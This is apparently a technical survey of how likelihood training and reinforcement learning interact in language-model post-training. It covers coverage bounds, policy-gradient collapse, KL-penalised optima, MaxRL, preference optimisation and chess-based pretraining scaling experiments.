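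For a softmax model with d adjustable weights on fixed features, the theorem gives a Cov_N of about d/n, and the bound depends only logarithmically on answer length. When the number of weights is very large, the leading term is √(σ²/(n · ln N)), where σ² is the sum, over the tokens of an answer, of how much the next token's features vary given the text so far. A long solution has a small σ² if most of its tokens are predictable. If every token is uncertain, σ² grows with length, and good coverage takes at least as many examples as the answer has tokens.

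Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, there was only one valid path. In another 5%, half of the layers had a fork, and a rule too hard for the model to learn determined which branch the data took. The remaining 1% had four forks, with the branch chosen at random. By the end of training, the KL divergence had grown in proportion to the number of layers, while Cov_N was about the same for all three lengths. Guessing adds ln 2 nats to the divergence at each fork whose rule the model can't learn. Since these forks occur in 5% of the graphs, they raise the average divergence by roughly 0.14 nats with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24. Cov_N stays about the same because the share of graphs on which the model guesses doesn't grow with length.

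Real training doesn't find the exact maximum of the likelihood, and this can bring back the dependence on length. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that sees each example once, Cov_N is in some cases at least of order T/(n · ln N). Rescaling each gradient by its size removes this dependence. Chen and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that Adam has a similar benefit.

### When a closer fit gives worse coverage

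The theorem also assumes that some model in Π matches the data distribution. Another graph experiment shows what can happen when the model can't match it. Each graph had eight intermediate layers, two of which had a fork, so there were four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the paths in the data followed the branch whose node number had the same parity as the layer's number at both forks. In the other 10%, they followed the opposite branch. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but extracting it was too hard for the model.

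To see the trade-off in a simplified version, suppose the model can't distinguish the two kinds and follows the majority rule with probability q and the minority rule with probability 1 − q.

| q | KL divergence | Cov_5 | Success with 1 sample | Success with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.965 |

Likelihood training moves q towards 0.9, where the KL divergence is lowest. This raises the success rate of a single sample but makes the right path through the minority graphs five times less likely.

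The trained transformers behaved similarly. Their KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Cov_N fell at first and was lowest about midway, when the model handled both kinds of graph equally well. Cov_N then rose as the model's fit improved on the majority graphs and worsened on the minority graphs. When Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints, KL divergence and Cov_N predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but Cov_N predicted it better for large N.

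The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can therefore have worse coverage than another checkpoint. For ordinary text, we can't choose a checkpoint by coverage directly, because computing Cov_N requires the true probability of each answer, which nobody knows. Distillation is an exception, because the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Computing the KL divergence also requires the true probabilities, but we can use the loss to rank models by KL divergence without them.

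Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints instead. They compare each candidate with every rival and measure the share of held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times the candidate's probability. A candidate's score is its largest share against any rival, and the lowest score wins. In the simplified example with N = 4, the model with q = 0.9 gives the minority answers a fifth of its rival's probability, so it scores 0.10. The model with q = 0.5 scores 0 and wins, because its rival never gives an answer more than 1.8 times its probability. In the graph experiment, the checkpoints that won the tournament had better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

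The tournament also has a guarantee that holds even if no candidate matches the data. For any a between 0 and 1, the winner's coverage at the threshold N^(1+a) is nearly as good as the best candidate's at N^a, apart from an added error of order 1/N^(1−a) and a term that shrinks with the number of held-out examples. Maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues construct an example with two models, one slightly wrong on a common prompt and the other exactly right on that prompt but badly wrong on a rare one. Maximum likelihood can pick the model that is badly wrong on the rare prompt, because the loss averages over prompts.

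### The data must contain rewarded answers

These results concern how well the model covers its data. They help with a task only if the data cover the task. Chen and colleagues give the example of data that are correct 10% of the time. Take as the target a policy that keeps only the correct answers in the data, in their original proportions. It gives each of them ten times its probability in the data, so

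Cov_N(target, model) ≤ 10 · Cov_{N/10}(data, model)

Correct answers make up a tenth of the data, so if the model underrates 0.5% of the data by a factor of 100 or more, it underrates at most 5% of the target's answers by a factor of 1,000 or more. The share reaches 5% if all of the underrated answers are correct.

If only one answer in a thousand is correct, the same 0.5% could include every correct answer, so the guarantee is useless. The average over prompts can mislead too. Data that are always right on a tenth of the prompts and always wrong on the rest are also correct 10% of the time on average, but they contain no correct answers for most prompts.

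Likelihood and reward therefore agree only partly. A model that perfectly fits the data in which 10% of answers are correct also reproduces the mistakes, but 90% of the time, a set of 22 samples from it includes at least one correct answer, which a reward can distinguish from the mistakes.

### What poor coverage costs

A cleverer algorithm might be able to find good answers without good coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined this by counting two costs separately: how many answers an algorithm samples from the model, and how many it sends for grading. The goal is the policy π* that maximises expected reward minus β times the drift from the initial policy π₀. Their coverage coefficient is

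C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

This is the single worst ratio, whereas Cov_N is the share of answers whose ratio exceeds a threshold. If R_max is the largest possible reward, the number of samples is at least of order

min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

The exponential term appears because π* is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(R_max/β). Suppose one answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. If π₀ gives the rewarded answer a probability of 0.001, C_cov is about 960, close to the 1,000 samples needed to see it once. If π₀ gives it a probability of one in a million, C_cov is about 21,600, just under the cap of 22,000. It stays this low because the penalty is so strong that even π* produces the answer only 2% of the time.

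Foster and colleagues prove the bound for softmax models with fixed features and a single prompt. The exact theorem has exp(1/(2β)) for a largest reward of 1, requires enough features, and doesn't cover algorithms that grade at least an eighth of all possible answers. In the proof, one hidden answer earns the high reward, and the algorithm has two ways to find it. It can sample from π₀, which takes about C_cov tries, or try other settings of the model's weights until one makes the answer likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features.

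Poor coverage doesn't have to increase the number of grades needed. In these models, the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the answer. Without noise, grading about d answers with sufficiently different features would determine the weights, which predict the reward of every other answer, including answers that π₀ almost never gives. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs only about d²/ε² grades however poor the coverage is. But an algorithm that knows which features earn a high reward still has to find an answer with those features among exponentially many, and nobody has shown that XPO can do its part of this search efficiently.

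Foster and colleagues designed another algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few samples and few grades when coverage is good. It first draws many answers from π₀, then requests grades only when the features of two answers differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered. It can therefore draw more samples when coverage is poor, while the number of grades stays limited by d. Methods that grade every answer they sample need more grades as well as more samples when coverage is poor.

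### From best-of-N to policy gradients

Chen and colleagues give guarantees for best-of-N and say that the minimal conditions for RL are unknown. Best-of-N always samples from the initial policy, but a policy-gradient method samples from a policy that changes during training and whose coverage can get worse.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this can undo the advantage of a good initial policy. In their one-prompt example, the initial policy gives the best answer with probability at least 1/6, so best-of-N needs only a few samples. But REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best reward, even with exact gradients, and with a KL penalty of any strength towards the initial policy. Expected reward rises from the beginning, but the probability of the best answer shrinks towards zero for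 a long time, and so does the gradient that could restore it.

An example with three answers shows how this begins. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has probability 0.20, a nearly-as-good one earns 0.95 and has probability 0.65, and a bad one earns 0 and has probability 0.15. The expected reward is 0.82. As in the first section, the push on each answer's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and this average. The push is +0.04 for the best answer and +0.09 for the nearly-as-good one, which gets more because it is more probable. After normalisation, the probability of the best answer falls slightly while expected reward rises.

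With a 0-or-1 reward and a single prompt, this can't happen, because the expected reward is the total probability of the correct answers. Partial credit makes it possible, and having many prompts that share parameters may too. Huang and colleagues also prove that repeatedly resetting the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy avoids the collapse in softmax models with fixed features. The number of samples and steps needed then depends only polynomially on the initial coverage.

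Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a more favourable result for a setting with one correct answer per prompt and a 0-or-1 reward. If the initial policy gives the correct answer probability α, a version of policy gradient that also uses samples from the initial policy can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² graded answers, where γ measures how clearly the features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. If the initial policy does no better than random guessing on a prompt, the number of graded answers needed can grow exponentially with answer length.

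They tested this on a synthetic task with answers of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. The prompts formed 32 clusters, and for four of them the likelihood-trained model gave the correct answer a probability below 10^(−12). Those four clusters had not improved after 4,000 RL steps with 1,024 samples each. They improved when the reward checked the answer after every token, because the model then had to find only one correct token at a time. In the worst case, this reduces the search from 32^128 possible answers to about 32 × 128 tokens.

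Experiments on language models are consistent with this. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used RL to teach models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for the full text. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned it after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. These models also differ in size, but the team varied the starting probability directly too. SFT on the quotation made RL succeed quickly, and training a model to avoid the quotation made RL fail. A policy at 0.5% should still produce the quotation about once in 200 samples, so the starting probability below which RL fails probably depends on how many answers each run samples. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit applies only to sparse rewards, and that with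 accurate partial credit, RL can teach behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows.

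## When do likelihood and reward agree, and when do they conflict?

RL starts from a policy that fits its training data and then changes the policy, which usually makes the fit worse. With a KL penalty, the best policy has a simple formula, which we can use to calculate exactly how much worse the fit gets and to identify when it doesn't get worse.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, penalised RL maximises E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Define a new policy

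π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

β · log Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

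The formula multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by exp(r/β) and rescales. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their relative odds, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero. When the reward is 0 or 1 and β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the success-conditioned distribution, the distribution obtained by sampling from π₀ and discarding every wrong answer. Several of the methods below target this distribution.

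### How much the likelihood loss rises

Suppose that SFT has worked perfectly, so that π₀ gives each answer the same probability as the demonstrations do. After RL, the loss on an answer y is

−log π*(y) = −log π₀(y) − r(y)/β + log Z

Averaging over the demonstrations gives

rise in loss = log Z − E[r]/β = KL(π₀ ‖ π*)

The last step holds because the rise in loss is the average of log(π₀/π*) under π₀. This average is never negative, as expected, because π₀ already had the lowest possible loss.

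Take a prompt with three demonstrated answers: A with probability 0.6 and reward 1, B with probability 0.3 and reward 0, and C with probability 0.1 and reward 1.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Drift (nats) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.864 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.945 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
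| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.00002 | 0.143 | 0.99998 | 0.356 | 2.64 |

A stays six times as likely as C throughout. If C had the sounder reasoning, this reward would do nothing to favour it.

The whole rise in loss comes from B. At β = 0.1, A and C are more likely than before, which lowers the average loss by 0.25 nats, but B adds 2.89. As β falls further, the total rise in loss grows roughly as 0.3/β, while the drift can never exceed ln(1/0.7) = 0.357. The drift stays small because it is averaged over the current policy's answers, which almost never include B.

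The first gains in reward raise the loss very little. At β = 10, expected reward rises by 0.021 and the loss by 0.001 nats. For large β, the gain in reward is about Var(r)/β and the rise in loss is about Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward among the demonstrated answers. If all these answers earn the same reward, the variance is zero, the factor exp(r/β) cancels against Z, and π* equals π₀. For a model that fits its demonstrations perfectly, the conflict and the room for improvement both come from differences in reward among the demonstrated answers.

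Few models fit the demonstrations that well. If the demonstrations follow a different distribution from the model's, the change in loss is log Z − E_data[r]/β, which can be negative. Suppose the demonstrations of the same three answers are correct 90% of the time, while the model is still correct 70% of the time. RL at β = 1 then lowers the loss by 0.11 nats, and RL at β = 0.1 raises it by 0.64. If the demonstrations are always correct, this kind of RL can't raise the loss, because E_data[r]/β is then 1/β and log Z is at most 1/β. Developers often filter demonstrations for correctness, and in that case likelihood and reward mostly agree.

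### Are the two stages inseparable?

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that whichever of SFT and RL comes second damages what the first achieved. They argue that developers should treat the two as a joint optimisation problem.

Niu and colleagues' first theorem is the derivation above. It assumes that SFT matches the demonstrations exactly, that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, that rewards are bounded, and that RL reaches the penalised optimum. Under these assumptions, RL cannot lower the likelihood loss. Niu and colleagues also correctly state that the loss strictly increases whenever RL improves the reward. If the reward is constant for each prompt, the loss does not change.

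The second theorem covers SFT after RL. It assumes that SFT moves the policy away from the RL policy by a distance between some minimum and maximum, and concludes that expected reward falls. The proof also needs the reward to fall by at least a fixed amount for every nat of movement. Niu and colleagues infer this from RL having reached a maximum, but it doesn't follow when several answers share the highest reward. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives A probability 0.857 and C probability 0.143 earns the full reward, and SFT on C alone would move it by almost 2 nats without lowering that reward. RL with a KL penalty also stops short of the highest reward, so SFT on correct answers could raise the reward. The policy at β = 1 earns 0.864, while a policy that gives only A or C earns 1.

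Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, using a dataset of 10,657 labelled sentences. The reward was +1 for the correct label and −1 otherwise. When GRPO followed SFT, the likelihood loss on test examples jumped immediately and ended above that of the original base model. When SFT followed GRPO, the average reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), compared with 0.385 (about 69%) for the base model.

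These results show interference, but the first theorem doesn't explain them. The demonstrations were correct labels, so they should all earn +1, and the formula then predicts no rise in loss. The loss may have risen because the RL reward was strict about format, and an answer in the SFT model's format could earn −1 even with the right label. RL may also have made the model more confident in its wrong answers, which the likelihood loss penalizes heavily.

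Even if the stages interfere, joint training is not necessarily better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual sequence, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with five methods that blend or alternate the two. All used the same 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B |
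|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 62.5 | 21.5 |

Earlier papers had found the opposite, and Limozin and colleagues traced much of the difference to two software bugs that weakened the SFT baselines. The more serious one, in the training library DeepSpeed, passed only the first part of each batch's gradient to the optimiser. Fixing both bugs raised the Qwen model's average score on six benchmarks after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the comparisons had favoured them.

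Most of the scores for mixed methods are the published ones. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the five methods, once each, and got lower scores than the methods' developers had reported. The Llama result fits the earlier account of why RL needs a good start. After SFT, the model started RL with about 60% of the available reward, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly.

### When the likelihood loss is a poor guide

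A rise in likelihood loss matters only if the loss measures something that developers want. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues tested this in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023). Their models output a sequence of tokens, such as the coordinates and class of each object in an image. The researchers trained the models on likelihood first, then used REINFORCE with rewards based on the standard measures for each task.

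| Task and measure | After likelihood training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, mean average precision | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Object detection, average recall | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| Labelling every pixel, panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Captioning with the smaller model, CIDEr | 120.0 | 134.5 |

Recall is the share of objects that the model finds, and average precision also penalises false or badly ranked boxes. The gain in average precision came partly from reward and partly from a supervised loss, which Pinto and colleagues used to train the model to predict how accurate its boxes were.

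One captioning experiment tested whether likelihood picks out good answers. Up to 10,000 captions per image were sampled from the likelihood-trained model, and the most likely one was kept. Its CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, improved with more samples but stayed well below that of the reward-trained model. Some of the sampled captions had very high CIDEr scores, but they weren't the most likely ones.

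A model with a higher loss can also be a better starting point for RL. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) modifies SFT to train less on demonstrations the model has already learned. The method records the loss on each demonstration before training, then at each step skips the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most from that recorded value.

They first tried the idea on graphs with eight valid paths, only one of which earned a reward. Standard SFT reached the lowest likelihood loss and the highest pass@1, but all three filtering rules they tested gave a much higher pass@8. On OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, TailSFT often raised pass@16, by as much as 16.8 percentage points on coding and 3.1 on mathematics. On the coding benchmark MBPP+, pass@16 rose from 74.7% to 78.8% while pass@1 fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. On the mathematics benchmark OMEGA-500, neither score changed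 much. After GRPO, pass@1 was up to 3.9 points higher for models that started from TailSFT than for those that started from standard SFT.

Malladi and colleagues explain the benefit by treating the initial model's success-conditioned distribution as the target. In the three-answer example, the target is 0.857 for A and 0.143 for C. Ten demonstrations drawn from it have a 21% chance of containing no C, in which case standard SFT drives the probability of C towards zero. Stopping training on A once its probability has grown by a set factor leaves some probability for other answers. Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the right factor, this rule gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT, though choosing the factor well is a separate problem.

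*GIFT* (2026) addresses the same mismatch by deriving a new SFT target from the overall objective of SFT and RL, so that SFT prepares the model for KL-penalised RL.

### The likelihood of success

So far, likelihood has meant the probability of a demonstrated answer. When the reward is 0 or 1, we can also define p, the probability that the model's answer passes the check, whatever its wording. In the 17 × 6 example, the worked solution has probability 0.20, but p is 0.30. Training can maximise the logarithm of either probability.

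SFT can be written as RL with an unusual reward. Jiang and colleagues point out that the SFT gradient for a demonstration y′ equals the gradient of expected reward when the reward is 1/π(y′) for that exact answer and 0 for all others, with the reward held fixed during the update. A demonstration with probability 0.20 therefore has an implied reward of 5, and one with probability 0.001 has an implied reward of 1,000. This explains why SFT can quickly raise the probability of an answer that RL would hardly ever sample.

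In *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018) made a similar connection by adding an entropy bonus to the penalised objective. They showed that maximum likelihood is the special case in which an exact match with the training text gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets minus infinity. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood lies between this case and ordinary RL. It trains on altered versions of the reference text, sampling the better-scoring versions more often, so it explores text close to the data without relying on the model's own samples.

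The two objectives are even closer when the likelihood being maximised is the probability of success. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studied models that translate instructions into short programs and are rewarded when the program reaches the right final state. Over a whole dataset, RL maximises the sum of the success probabilities, while maximum likelihood maximises their product.

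Suppose a model solves an easy problem with probability 0.90 and a hard one with probability 0.01. Raising either probability by 0.01 adds the same amount to their sum. But raising the easy one multiplies their product by about 1.01, while raising the hard one doubles it. Maximum likelihood maximizes the product, so it puts far more weight on the hard problem.

However, it doesn't help the model choose among several rewarded answers to the same problem. Guu and colleagues found that training examples had, on average, at least 1,600 programs that reached the right state, nearly all of them through steps that didn't match the instruction. Under both objectives, a wrong program that is 100 times as likely as the intended one gets 100 times the weight in the update. For the same reason, A and C stay at six to one. Guu and colleagues changed the update to weight rewarded programs more equally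 and added randomness to the search for them.

### Ordinary RL as a first-order approximation

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, turned this connection into a method for language models, which they call MaxRL. It starts from the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

For p = 0.30, the logarithm is −1.204, and the first three terms are −0.700, −0.245 and −0.114. Since (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k, the gradient is

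∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ · ∇pass@2 + ⅓ · ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL follows only ∇pass@1, so expected reward is the first-order term of the log-likelihood of success.

Keeping the first T terms gives a family of objectives between the two. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so the T terms together multiply ∇p by

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p

With T = 1 the weight is 1, as in ordinary RL. As T grows it approaches 1/p, as in maximum likelihood.

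| Success rate p | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, T = 16 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 15.9 | 1,000 |

The values in the GRPO column hold only if the group's standard deviation matches the true one. With groups of 16, the weight at p = 0.001 is only about 4. GRPO also gives equal weight to problems the model solves 90% of the time and problems it solves 10% of the time.

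MaxRL needs only a small change to REINFORCE. When K of N samples are correct, REINFORCE sums ∇log π over the correct ones and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. Given at least one success, the average of ∇log π over the successes has expectation ∇log p. Multiplying this by the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the gradient of the objective with T = N. Drawing more samples therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, which lowers T to N − 1.

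If all the samples fail, MaxRL has nothing to learn from either. It makes better use of rare successes, but it doesn't produce them.

Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training with enough samples. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, even with many samples.

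They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes, after a short supervised phase so that it sometimes succeeded. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the other samples' average reward as a baseline. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. When a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of grade-school problems, RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes, and its pass@k fell less.

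The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's and the base model's. With a perfect checker to select correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate. MaxRL's derivation depends on a reward of 0 or 1, so it doesn't carry over directly to partial credit.

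### One likelihood rule for every stage

If p is the probability that the model π answers correctly, then ∇log p is the average of ∇log π over the model's correct answers. SFT would compute the same gradient if those answers were its demonstrations. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to train every stage with the same likelihood loss, changing only the data. Pretraining uses a general corpus, midtraining uses a smaller and more carefully chosen one, SFT uses demonstrations, and RL uses correct answers from a recent copy of the model.

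Each training token has a weight, which is 1 for text from a corpus or a demonstration and 0 for prompts and wrong answers. For a correct answer from the model, the weight is 1 divided by the share of samples that were correct. Ordinary REINFORCE also fits this scheme, because it trains on the same correct answers but gives more weight to prompts that the model often solves.

Developers can therefore mix the sources instead of using them in the usual sequence of stages. Song and colleagues compared mixing with staging on reasoning puzzles, using 124-million-parameter models trained from scratch. The mixed runs added midtraining data to the last part of pretraining and continued to use it during RL. The best mixed run ended with higher accuracy than the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before RL, the staged model had been more accurate on the standard puzzles.

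Staged training reached higher accuracy at intermediate computing budgets, while mixed training was more accurate at large ones. Staged training was also often ahead on pass@16, except on the largest puzzles.

A second set of runs, using a 760-million-parameter model, measured the conflict between likelihood and reward more directly. During RL on mathematics, up to 5% of the training tokens came from a general midtraining corpus. The loss on held-out text from that corpus fell below its starting value in every run that mixed in this data, but rose in the staged run, where the extra midtraining came before RL. As the share of midtraining data grew, mathematics accuracy fell very slightly and coding accuracy fell more clearly. A KL penalty towards the base model also limited the rise in loss, but a penalty strong enough to limit it well reduced mathematics accuracy much more than mixing in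 midtraining data did.

These results seem to contradict Limozin and colleagues' finding that mixing did worse. One likely reason is that the five methods they compared mixed demonstrations into RL in place of a separate SFT stage, so the model had to learn to produce correct answers and improve on them at the same time. Song and colleagues always ran RL after a long period of likelihood training. Their models were also much smaller, most runs had only one RL task, and the best mixture varied with the task and the measure. Song and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a finished model to a new task still requires a separate stage.

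### When RL is a detour back to likelihood

The usual method for training on human preferences has two stages. It uses maximum likelihood to fit a reward model to labels showing which of two answers people prefer, and then applies RL. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why this works better than fitting the policy to the labels directly, even though the RL stage adds no new human judgements.

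The direct method relies on the formula for π*. A common model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Since r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z, the difference in reward is

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · log(π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β · log(π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

The unknown Z cancels when the log-ratios of two answers are subtracted. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the difference for A and B is log(0.740/0.6) − log(0.136/0.3) = 1, which equals the difference in their rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore skip the reward model and choose the policy that makes the human labels most likely.

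Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, both stages must find their exact optimum, and, if there is a KL penalty, the network must be able to represent the best policy overall. The equivalence holds for any amount of preference data. They also prove that a linear form of SPIN, an algorithm that trains against the model's own samples, has the same expected gradient as plain SFT, because the extra term is the average of ∇log π over the model's own answers, which is always zero.

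In practice, the two-stage route did better than the direct one when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise online posts, as judged by GPT-4o. They used DPO for both routes to rule out differences between optimisers. Both versions also started from the same SFT model, used the same human labels and took the same number of steps. The direct version trained on the human-labelled pairs. The two-stage version drew 25 summaries per post from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst.

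They then tested several explanations for this advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made little difference, although more of the model's own samples should have helped if they simply made optimisation easier. They also repeated the comparison using original pairs that all came from the SFT model. Two-stage training then only roughly matched direct DPO when it started from the SFT model, but it still improved the policy that direct DPO had produced. A wider range of data for the reward model therefore can't explain the whole advantage.

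Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. Writing a good summary requires many choices that fit together, but a rule for recognising one may be fairly simple. If training needs less data to find simple rules, the reward model will become accurate sooner than a policy fitted directly. RL then only has to find a policy that does well under this simple rule, and far fewer policies do so than the network could represent. They prove that, under further conditions, the two-stage method is the same as maximum likelihood over this smaller set of policies.

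Some of their measurements support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy. A standard reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than one built from a policy's token probabilities.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears when checking an output is no easier than producing it. In one test, the summaries were two words long, and the two-stage method gained at most about 1 percentage point in win rate. In another, the score was word overlap with a particular human summary, so a good checker would have to know that summary and could write it out, and the two-stage method gained nothing. On ordinary summaries, it kept a lead of 10 to 12 points even with less preference data. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because shortening the summaries may also have left less room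 for improvement of any kind, and all of these tests involve a single task.

The puzzle arises because the reward model learns from the same labels as the policy. A verifiable reward adds information that the demonstrations don't contain, such as whether a newly generated program passes its tests. RL with such a reward can therefore beat likelihood training on the demonstrations even when checking outputs is no easier to learn than producing them.

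## How does the amount of pretraining data change what reinforcement learning gains?

More pretraining data usually lowers the likelihood loss, and RL usually does better from a model with a lower loss. Measuring how much better, and when the same compute would help more in RL, requires many RL runs from checkpoints that differ only in their pretraining. With ordinary language models, each run takes a lot of compute, and the pretraining data are too large and mixed to control. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the experiment practical by training small language models to play chess.

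### A chess version of the pipeline

The models process a chess game as a sequence of moves. Each move is four tokens, which give the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The pretraining runs used between about 200 million and 52 billion tokens.

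SFT then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. To make the demonstrations, the researchers sampled lines of play from a pretrained 200-million-parameter model, listed them one after another, and used a chess engine to pick the best line as the answer. The last stage was RL on puzzles with a single best move at each step. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

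The team ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, all with the same SFT recipe. The test set had 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models rarely solved puzzles at the hardest level, so the team left that level out of the average scores.

### A law with a level and a slope

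The score of a model during RL usually follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of RL compute. Most of the chess runs were too short to reach the flat top of the curve, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each run instead:

score = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the RL compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOPs. R_ref is the fitted score at C_ref, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The law was fitted to pass@1 on the third and fourth difficulty levels, where the models still had room to improve.

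Pretraining loss predicted the level, R_ref, very well. The rank correlation between the two, which compares only the order of the runs, was −0.93 with a reference of 10^16 FLOPs and −0.99 with 10^20. The fitted curve is

R_ref = 0.031 + 130 · exp(−12.85 · loss)

The team fitted a similar curve to the scores before RL, though less tightly. Evaluating both curves at three losses shows how the gain from RL changes:

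| Pretraining loss | Score after SFT | Score after 10^20 FLOPs of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

In each row, RL multiplies the score by roughly 2.3 to 2.5, so a higher starting score leads to a larger absolute gain. Much of the ranking already existed before RL, when the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.92.

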